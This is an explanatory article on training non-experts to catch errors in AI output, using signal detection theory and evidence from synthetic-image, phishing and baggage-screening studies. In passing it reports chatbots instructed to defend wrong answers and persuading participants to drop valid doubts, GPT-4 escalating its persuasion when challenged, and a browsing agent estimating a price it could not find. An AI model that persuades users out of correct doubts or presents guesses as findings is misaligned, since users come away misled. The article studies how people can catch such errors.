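# Training non-experts to catch errors in AI-generated work

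## What is being trained, and how much do untrained people miss?

Training non-experts to catch errors in AI-generated work means teaching people to review work they could not reliably produce or judge without help. AI systems now write summaries, computer programs, data analyses and lessons for these non-experts, or novices, who then have to decide whether the result is fit to use. The same person can be an expert on one piece of work and a novice on another. An accountant knows what a balance sheet should look like but may not know whether a Python program is right.

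The task begins when someone receives finished AI work and ends when that person accepts, corrects or rejects it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) note that researchers disagree about what human oversight of AI should include but agree that spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part of it. They add that most controlled studies use rather artificial checking tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about exact percentages from experiments.

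Four kinds of intervention aim to make reviewers better. Practice on planted errors has people review material containing mistakes that a trainer inserted, usually with feedback on what they missed. Exposure to failures lets people see a system go wrong before they have to rely on it. Instruction in critical evaluation teaches general habits, such as tracing a claim to its source. Review checklists and on-screen prompts direct the reviewer's attention during the review. Much of the evidence comes from baggage screening, industrial process control and research on misinformation, because few controlled trials have tested any of these interventions on AI output.

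### Where a review can fail

Suppose that the manager of a small charity asks a chatbot to summarise a forty-page report on local housing. According to the report, rents rose by 4.1%, but the summary gives the figure as 14%. To catch this, the manager must first decide to check the summary, and then find the one wrong figure among many right ones. The manager must then make sure that it is an error and not, say, a figure for a different period. Finally, the manager must correct the figure, discard the summary or ask someone who knows. If the manager fails at any of these steps, the wrong figure gets through.

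An experiment with programmers gives a rough idea of the stages at which people fail to catch errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build short functions with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied automatic tests did not pick up. There were 71 such cases with a usable outcome. Participants checked beyond the required tests in 65 of them, but they examined a risk connected with what the program was supposed to do in only 40, and they produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came by other routes, for a total of 28.

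So most people checked something, and the largest loss came from checking the wrong thing. In one task the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, rereading the summary to see whether it makes sense won't tell the charity manager whether the rent figure is right, but looking it up in the report will.

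The first step probably fails more often at work than it did in this study, where it failed in six of 71 cases. The participants knew that they were being studied, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality. In interviews before the study, 12 regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and once the system had done well a few times.

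The experiment closest to the housing report is in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The 77 participants had fifteen minutes to summarise a 700-word scientific article with a chatbot's help. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to work eleven altered facts into its summary, such as that a sneeze flushes out cells, where the article said particulates. The article was on the screen, so participants could have checked the summary against it. Those who kept more of the altered facts tended to skim and then paste long blocks of text, and one of them reported that after "a rough review" the summary was "basically consistent with the article". Those who kept fewer were more likely to have read the article carefully at the start. This is a correlation, and time pressure or weak motivation could have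 caused both the skimming and the errors.

People who suspect an error may also struggle to be sure of it, and the chatbot can make this harder. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, working with a chatbot instructed to defend a wrong ranking. Nine participants hesitated, raised their doubts with the chatbot and then adopted its answer. One described raising a disagreement with it, "and it convinced me". Because the chatbot was instructed not to back down, we can't infer from this result how often ordinary systems persuade people to drop their doubts. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study "GenAI as a Power Persuader", told MIT Sloan that GPT-4 escalated its persuasion when users challenged it. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, asking the system that made a mistake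 is a poor way to confirm the mistake.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether errors remain. In the programming experiment, participants left 43 silent defects unfixed, and for 34 of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People also notice problems and let them pass. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Sometimes letting an error go is reasonable, as when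 one participant got five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably enough.

A reviewer who misses an error and one who notices it but does nothing leave the same final product, so Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured doubt and action separately in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience rated how far they agreed with an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, and could then revise their own scores. The researchers had falsified 26 of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The agreement ratings scored 0.77 at separating false scores from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

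### Errors that careful reading exposes, and errors that it does not

A patient reviewer with the source document and a search engine can find some errors without knowing the subject, such as a summary that contradicts its source, a column of figures that does not add up, or a reference to an article that does not exist. Other errors are consistent with everything on the page, and only someone who knows the subject can recognize them.

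*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in four of ten AI-generated statements about a set of data. In some, the code calculated the right result but the sentence misreported it, so a reader could catch the error by comparing the two. In others, the code left out a filter that would have restricted the data to the relevant cases. The sentence then matched the calculation, but both were wrong. To catch that kind of error, a reader has to know which filter the question called for.

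The harder kind of error is common in scholarly work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists examined AI answers to questions about research papers, and all ten found errors. Some answers got basic scientific principles wrong or conflated technical concepts. Another, about how newer studies differed from older ones, gave generic contrasts and left out the main advance in method. A novice would see nothing wrong with that answer. Five of the specialists worried that plausible-sounding statements would mislead non-experts.

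The distinction affects how far experimental results generalise. Dong and colleagues discarded any falsified score that a rater could have recognised only with knowledge from outside the video. This is sensible, since participants must be able in principle to find the errors, but hit rates from such studies probably overstate reviewers' ability to catch errors. Success rates vary widely even among findable errors. Participants in the programming experiment fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% of the time in the hardest, so any average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

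A novice can use a textbook or a search to catch an error that takes subject knowledge to recognize, but must first suspect that something may be wrong.

### Terms for scoring a reviewer

A planted error is a known mistake that someone puts into material on purpose, for practice or to measure detection. Because the experimenter knows which items are faulty, they can score the reviewer. A hit is a flag on a faulty item, and a false alarm is a flag on a sound one. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error.

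*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) provides a realistic error rate. It found errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam (6.99%), even though the instructors had given the model the correct answers. It defined errors broadly, including anything that might confuse a student. A reviewer checking 1,000 such items might catch 50% of the faulty ones (the hit rate) and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). That reviewer would catch 35 of about 70 faulty items but also flag 93 of the 930 sound ones, so nearly three in four flags would be mistaken. Because the hit rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, researchers distinguish how well a reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones (sensitivity) from how readily the reviewer flags items in general (response bias).

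Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the manager copies the 14% into a funding application. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to notice a problem because the system did not report it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something like an omission error when they asked an agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts produced a wrong list, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section. There was no sign in the list that recipes were missing.

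Transfer is improvement on errors or tasks that differ from those practised. For example, someone who practised finding wrong percentages in housing reports shows transfer if they get better at catching wrong dates in contracts. Transfer matters a great deal because trainers can't plant every kind of mistake that an AI system will make.

### How much untrained people miss

The most useful baseline for novices comes from a study of people learning statistics. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most participants struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors even with access to reading materials and the internet. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an account from Li's university, describes the study's design and reports its figures.

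The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific factual errors on the topics under study, and put it in a setting much like a commercial online course. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook, and search engines whenever they wanted. Each chatbot answer had a button beneath it for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small payment to encourage reports.

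On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners whose chatbot made errors solved 25 to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a control group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work.

The 15% counts only reports, so it leaves out anyone who noticed an error and did not press the button. There cannot have been very many of them, given how far the practice scores fell. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed more than they would in a fully randomised trial, though a gap of some 35 points is a lot for such differences to explain. Learners also have a harder task than a reviewer signing off a finished document, because they have to absorb the material and judge it at the same time. But these learners had instructions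 to report problems, a reward for doing so and a textbook within reach, and the charity manager may have none of those.

Li's team found that some learners missed errors because they checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This rule is efficient for experts but close to useless for novices, because someone who knows little about statistics will rarely notice a conflict, and someone with mistaken knowledge may see one where the answer is correct. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better, particularly when the topic was new to them, and its fluent, confident manner encouraged this assumption. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

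Participants with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Errors reduced performance on the practice problems more for women and for participants with less prior knowledge. Li suggests withholding such chatbots until students have learned the basics.

Knowledge seems to help. In the programming experiment, self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but a similar pattern appears among radiologists. Experience with AI agents, as opposed to experience with Python, had no detectable association with success.

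People also accept wrong answers to puzzles that require no special knowledge, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why they miss errors. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Faulty answers lowered accuracy with or without time pressure or incentives, and participants who trusted AI more deferred to it more. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total, with rejection of faulty advice rising from 20% to 42% when people had an incentive to be right. Lack of motivation therefore explains much of the problem, at least on logic puzzles, where careful thought is enough to expose the error. Incentives would presumably help less when a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

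An alternative to training people is to change the chatbot. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried two designs in a similar setting. A less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. That fits the division between kinds of error, since having less text to read makes it easier to follow an argument and see where it breaks, but shortening a false statement doesn't make it easier to recognize as false.

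The second design expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong, so a learner who heeds it has reason to discount the good answers too. The researchers concluded that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material.

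## How can we tell better detection from greater suspicion?

In the study of the faulty statistics chatbot, learners with less trust in the chatbot reported more of its errors. They may have been better at recognising wrong answers, or just more willing to press the report button. Counting the errors that people catch can't separate these explanations, because a person who flags everything catches every error. Likewise, people who catch more mistakes after a course may have learned what mistakes look like, or may only have learned to distrust what they read.

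A high hit rate can go with poor judgement. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares how well people and AI models tell AI-generated portraits from photographs. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 96.2% of the generated portraits as AI, compared with 84.7% for human observers. But it also labelled 68.2% of the real photographs as AI, compared with 14.3% for the humans.

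### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which began in research on perception, gives separate scores for sensitivity and response bias. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues) applies it to news. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it for people who oversee AI.

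Suppose a reviewer feels some suspicion about every statement in an AI-written summary. Faulty statements arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine, and some correct statements look odd. On a graph with suspicion along the bottom, the correct statements form one bell curve and the faulty statements form another, further to the right and partly overlapping it. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags every statement above it.

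Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely each curve spreads. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. Response bias (c, for "criterion") is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily.

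Nobody can observe these curves directly, but the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) are enough to calculate d′ and c. Suppose a reviewer flags 20% of sound statements (F = 0.20) and 50% of faulty ones (H = 0.50). The top 20% of a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations above its average, so the threshold is 0.84 above the average sound statement. Half of a bell curve lies above its average, so the threshold is exactly at the average faulty statement. The two averages are therefore 0.84 standard deviations apart, which makes d′ 0.84. The threshold is 0.42 above the halfway point between them, so c is +0.42.

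The general formulas use the inverse normal function, z, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For the portraits, these formulas give a d′ of about 2.1 for the humans and 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. The model caught more of the generated portraits than the humans did but was worse at telling them from photographs. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did better than the humans overall and caught every generated portrait, though it mislabelled 22.7% of the photographs.

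The sign of c depends on what a study treats as the signal. Here the signal is a faulty item, but Batailler and colleagues use real news as the signal, so a positive c in their paper means a tendency to call news fake.

### Two courses with the same hit rate

At a hypothetical charity, staff begin with the rates above, catching 50% of faulty statements and wrongly flagging 20% of sound ones. The charity tries two courses on different staff, and both raise the hit rate to 70%. Course A also raises the false-alarm rate to 38%, while Course B leaves it at 20%. The last two columns of the table are based on staff then reviewing 1,000 statements, 50 of them faulty.

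| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | +0.42 | 25 | 190 |
| After Course A | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.83 | −0.11 | 35 | 361 |
| After Course B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | +0.16 | 35 | 190 |

Course A lowered the staff's threshold for flagging errors but taught them nothing about errors. Their manager could have got the same result by asking them to flag more. After the course, 9% of their flags point to a real error, down from 12% before training. After Course B, the figure is 16%.

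The value of c also falls after Course B, although staff flag no more sound statements than before. The curve for faulty statements has moved to the right, which moves the halfway point to the right too, while the threshold has stayed where it was. A lower c therefore doesn't prove by itself that people have become more suspicious of sound work, so it helps to check the false-alarm rate too.

The percentage of correct decisions is a poor substitute for either number because it depends heavily on the share of statements that are faulty. When 5% are faulty, Course A lowers the percentage correct from 78.5% to 62.4%, and someone who flagged nothing would score 95%. When half are faulty, Course A would raise it slightly, from 65% to 66%.

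### The ROC curve

A reviewer who only flags or passes each item reveals a single threshold. If reviewers rate their suspicion from 1 to 7, a researcher can get several thresholds from one set of ratings. The researcher first counts only the 7s as flags and calculates the hit rate and false-alarm rate, then does the same counting both 6s and 7s, and so on down the scale. Plotting each hit rate against its false-alarm rate produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

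Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example in which d′ is 1. A strict threshold gives a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. A looser threshold gives rates of 50% and 16%, and a still looser one gives 84% and 50%. All three pairs of rates lie on one curve. A person who becomes more suspicious moves along that curve, while a person who becomes more skilled moves to a higher one.

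The area under the curve sums this up as the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the charity example the area is about 0.72 before training, 0.72 after Course A and 0.83 after Course B.

Ratings take more effort to collect than yes-or-no answers, but they protect against a weakness in d′. The simple formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. The widths may well differ for AI output, where some errors are glaring and others nearly invisible.

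### Training people to recognise synthetic images

The results of a real course were closer to those of Course A than Course B. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to judge 32 faces, half of them photographs and half synthetic. After 16 faces, 95 people took a short course, while the other 89 could take a five-minute coffee break. The course taught people to examine a face region by region and showed them typical flaws, such as over-smooth skin and glasses that merge into the face.

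On the remaining 16 faces, the trained group scored 71.12% and the controls 68.33%, a gap of 2.79 points that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was small because the trained group recognised more of the synthetic faces (79.1%, against 58.3% for the controls) but also called more of the photographs synthetic (36.8%, against 21.6%).

Rehman and colleagues' averages are enough to estimate d′ and c. In the trained group, d′ rose from about 0.94 to 1.15, while c fell from +0.30 to −0.24. The controls stayed at about 0.99 and +0.30. The change in c alone would have raised the trained group's hit rate from 57% to about 76%. It actually rose to 79%, so most of the increase came from a greater readiness to answer "synthetic".

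The gain in sensitivity seems to come from the faces made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. These were half of the synthetic faces, and the other half came from a diffusion model, a newer type. Before the course, people caught 25% of the GAN faces, hardly more than the 22% of photographs that they called synthetic. Afterwards they caught 63%, and d′ for these faces rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. They also caught more of the diffusion faces, 95% instead of 89%, but only because they were calling more faces of every kind synthetic, including real ones, and d′ stayed at about 2.0. Each half of the experiment had only four faces of each type, so a different selection might give a different result.

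Other training has improved sensitivity with less effect on bias. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute talk between two sets of 40 images. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, and c fell by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The slides included a few photographs with flaws unrelated to AI, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated. This may have limited their suspicion. But the analysts also had unlimited time, whereas Rehman and colleagues showed each face for at most 15 seconds. The study also had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the gain.

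The headline result of the analysts' study, a 14.2-point rise in accuracy on real images, is much less reliable than the change in d′. One group of analysts saw image set A before the talk and set B afterwards, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The 14.2 points are the difference between the two groups' changes. Both groups heard the talk, so subtracting one change from the other largely cancels its effect and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Averaging the two changes instead gives a rise of about 3 points on real images and 8 points on AI-generated ones.

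Recognising a synthetic image means judging where it came from, which is a different task from finding mistakes, because an AI-written summary may be entirely correct. The viewer also has only the picture to go on, whereas a reviewer can often open the source. So the size of these gains is weak evidence of how much a course would help the charity manager. Teaching reviewers a list of warning signs probably carries the same danger, since odd-looking but correct statements are common in real documents.

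*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses signal detection theory on a task closer to the manager's. In two online experiments, people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Their error detection depended on what the researchers told them beforehand and how the screen presented the information.

### Why average ratings mislead

In many studies of misinformation, people rate the reliability of true and fake headlines, and researchers compare the average ratings. Higham and colleagues show that the gap between the averages depends partly on how people use the rating scale, so it can widen after training even if people haven't become better at telling true from fake.

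Higham encountered the problem when marking student essays. After moving from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where it was about 62%, Higham had to mark a batch again. Higham gave lower marks the second time, although the good essays still seemed good and the poor ones poor.

Subtracting the average rating for fake headlines from the average for true ones doesn't isolate detection, because the result also depends on how raters use the scale. Higham and colleagues modelled raters using a seven-point scale whose ability to tell true headlines from fake ones stayed constant (a d′ of 1). When the raters spread their answers across the scale, true headlines averaged 0.997 points higher than fake ones. The difference was 1.184 when they were more reluctant to give high ratings, and 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. The area under the ROC curve varied by only 0.019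 across the three cases.

This mistake has affected conclusions about real training. *Bad News* is an online game meant to protect players from misinformation, and an earlier study had found that it lowered ratings of fake posts more than ratings of true ones. Higham and colleagues reanalysed data from more than 1,200 players and found an area under the curve of 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Players had mostly become less willing to call anything reliable, though researchers still dispute what such games achieve. A course that asked people to rate their trust in AI summaries could likewise seem to improve detection when it had mostly made people more suspicious.

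### What a test of training needs

A test can measure false alarms only if it includes sound items. Higham and colleagues criticise an experiment in which a short video helped people identify manipulative techniques in statements. Every statement in the test used such a technique, so the test could not show whether viewers would also have seen manipulation in innocent statements.

Some of the correct items in a test should look wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out methods for testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring people only on the errors they catch "rewards suspicion". It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. Without these statements, a reviewer could do well by flagging whatever seems unusual.

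Researchers also have to decide what counts as an item, because a long report can be divided in different ways. Five wrong flags give a false-alarm rate of 2.5% if the items are 200 sound sentences, but could give a rate of 50% if the items are ten sound sections.

Quizzes about phishing, in which fraudsters imitate a trusted sender or website, can fail to separate skill from suspicion. In *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007) gave 40 people questions from existing quizzes and varied the share of phishing examples from 25% to 100%. The number of examples people flagged did not correlate with the number that were really phishing. After studying standard educational material, the participants took a second quiz with new questions and flagged a substantially larger share, but still without regard to the true number. A modest correlation could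 easily go undetected in a sample of 40, but these results are roughly what one would expect if the material had worked like Course A.

The test after training should use new items, since people may otherwise remember the answers. For instance, five of the images in Kamali and colleagues' final test had already appeared in the training slides. To measure whether the skill transfers, a test also needs to include kinds of error that the training didn't cover, along with new examples of the kinds it did.

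New items might be easier than the old ones, which is one reason to have a control group. In Rehman and colleagues' experiment, the controls scored almost the same on both halves, so the two sets of faces were probably about equally hard. Another useful comparison group would get no course, only an instruction to flag more. If that group did as well as the trained one, the course would not be worth running.

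The prevalence of errors in training material matters because people adjust to it. In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) trained 593 people on 40 emails, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. People who had seen a larger share of phishing flagged emails more readily, but the share had no detectable effect on their ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails. Taking away a point for each wrong answer had no detectable effect on either measure. People who practise on material that is half faulty may therefore flag work much too readily when only one item in twenty is faulty.

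Skill is hard to measure when errors are as rare as they are in real work. If 5% of statements are wrong, a test of 40 contains two errors. A reviewer who catches both has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, and adjusts false alarms in the same way. This turns two out of two into a hit rate of 0.83, but 20 out of 20 into 0.98, so a perfect scorer's d′ depends heavily on the length of the test. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore advises estimating sensitivity across several exercises. A sensible compromise would be to measure sensitivity on material with many errors, and bias separately in a long session with few.

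### When greater suspicion is worth having

People who take Course A catch ten more errors in 1,000 statements than people with no training, but they also raise 171 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 17 times as bad as raising a false alarm. For the charity manager, a false alarm might mean spending two minutes looking up a figure, while a wrong figure in a funding application could lose the charity its grant. If someone is reading a summary out of curiosity, the extra checking would probably waste their time.

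The value of a course depends on how common errors are. If half of the 1,000 statements were faulty, trainees from Course A would catch 100 more errors and raise 90 more false alarms, so the course would be worth having even if a false alarm were as harmful as a missed error.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no separate reward, a reviewer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

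β = (share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If 5% of items are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 19, so the reviewer should flag an item only on strong evidence. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best threshold is halfway between the two curves. If a miss is even worse than that, the reviewer should flag even some items that look more sound than faulty.

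One government ministry applied this kind of reasoning to phishing. It asked staff to report any doubtful email because it considered a false alarm much less harmful than a successful attack, according to *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, which describes a field experiment there. The ministry's security department did not describe false alarms as a problem at the time, but the researchers had no data on them. They warn that similar campaigns could burden IT departments elsewhere.

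False alarms do the least harm when a flag leads to a check rather than straight to a rejection. In the experiments with faces, calling a photograph synthetic was the final decision, but a reviewer with the source at hand can look up a suspicious figure and keep it if it is right. Suppose staff looked up every flagged statement after Course A, at two minutes each. They would spend about 13 hours on the 1,000 statements, six more than before training, and would correct ten more errors without discarding any sound statements. A course that only made people more suspicious would then have improved the finished work. This is less likely with errors that take subject knowledge to recognise, because a novice may be unable to settle the doubt and will have to ask an expert or discard sound work.

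## Do planted threats make baggage screeners better at finding real ones?

Airport screeners rarely find out whether they were right. They clear thousands of harmless bags and may never see a real bomb, so they can seldom learn from mistakes, and their employers can't easily measure how well they search. Many airports therefore plant threats using a system called threat image projection (TIP).

### How threat image projection works

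The system holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, explosives and other prohibited items. It occasionally picks one and merges it into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, adjusting its colour and brightness to suit the objects it overlaps. The screener decides as usual whether the bag needs a closer look. If the screener flags the threat, a message immediately reveals that it was a projection. The system records every hit and miss.

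In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Many European airports have a similar rule, and screeners there who fall short must also pass a test before they go back to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

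Airports use TIP to train screeners by showing them threats they would otherwise hardly ever see. They also use it to measure screeners' performance, since they know which bags contain a projection, and to keep screeners alert, which it may do by making threats more common. Projections usually appear in 1–4% of images, according to Buser (2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. TIP could do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, it might measure screeners accurately without making them better at finding bombs.

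Becker and colleagues describe the most direct evidence that planted threats help, a comparison of airports with and without TIP. Threat detection rose at the airports that had adopted it, relative to the others, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports may change their training or management when they bring in a new system, which could also improve detection. American TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check whether the benefit holds in the United States. Most of the remaining evidence comes from laboratory searches, usually by students.

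### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% (cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 2025). Wolfe's team later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners (2013). Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items (*The ultra-rare-item effect*).

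Searchers may miss rare targets for several reasons. People who seldom find anything may stop searching sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before calling an object a threat (a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms). People who have recently seen several guns look quickly at anything gun-shaped, but this guidance of attention may fade when guns stop appearing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) mentions that in some circumstances people may get into the habit of pressing the "no" button. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers disengage from the task when targets are rare.

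The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (a difference of 1.80 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13). The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. A stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation, because eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) found that searchers also look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

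Making people search more thoroughly has mostly failed to reduce the effect. Becker and colleagues list failed attempts such as showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at, making them wait before answering, and splitting the image in half. The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick out the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this method flags an item in every bag, and when other researchers added a second question, whether that item really was a target, the effect came back.

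Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only a short burst of frequent targets with feedback on each answer increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also increased false alarms.

Feedback was part of the successful remedy, even though Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer makes the low-prevalence effect worse. The likely explanation is that feedback teaches people how common targets are. When targets are rare and feedback follows every answer, people mostly hear that they were right to say no. In the burst, half of the images contained a target, so people came away expecting more of them. TIP should have the same effect, since its messages only concern bags that contain a threat.

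### Experiments with planted targets

Wolfe's team put the extra targets in one block, whereas TIP scatters them through the working day. Becker and colleagues compared the two arrangements. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another 250 with 50 extra displays added. For about half the students, the extra displays came in one block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the rest, the extra displays were scattered and all contained a T. After each extra display, the students got feedback, with a red circle around any T.

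Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also spent longer on displays without a T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, which suggests they were slower to give up.

The second experiment is the most important for planting errors because it tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find another. It had 160 students look for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. They tended to improve more on a letter the more often it was planted.

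To see why, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students, planting one target letter four times as often as the other. Students found 68.0% of targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, although they did not inspect more letters before giving up. They were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. They tended to look first at letters resembling the commonly planted target, which supports the idea that planted targets guide attention. Stopping later may also contribute, since students in the other three experiments took longer over displays without a target.

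The fourth experiment removed the feedback for about half of its 81 students, so they couldn't tell planted displays from ordinary ones. Across both groups, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the rise did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because students without it missed about 30% of the planted targets, and missed targets can't make targets seem more common. The group with feedback also had a higher hit rate overall (75.1%, against 68.0%). However, these averages include the displays without planted targets, where neither group received feedback, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

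Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets may improve sensitivity, since hits rose without a detectable rise in false alarms. But the same result could appear if students merely became more willing to report a target. If those in the fourth experiment began with a false-alarm rate of 1%, then under the simple signal detection model, a shift in willingness that raised hits from 68.7% to 74.4% would raise false alarms only to about 1.6%. That is less than one extra false alarm per student in 120 empty displays, which would be easy to miss. The eye movements are better evidence of a real improvement, because students looked in the right places more often.

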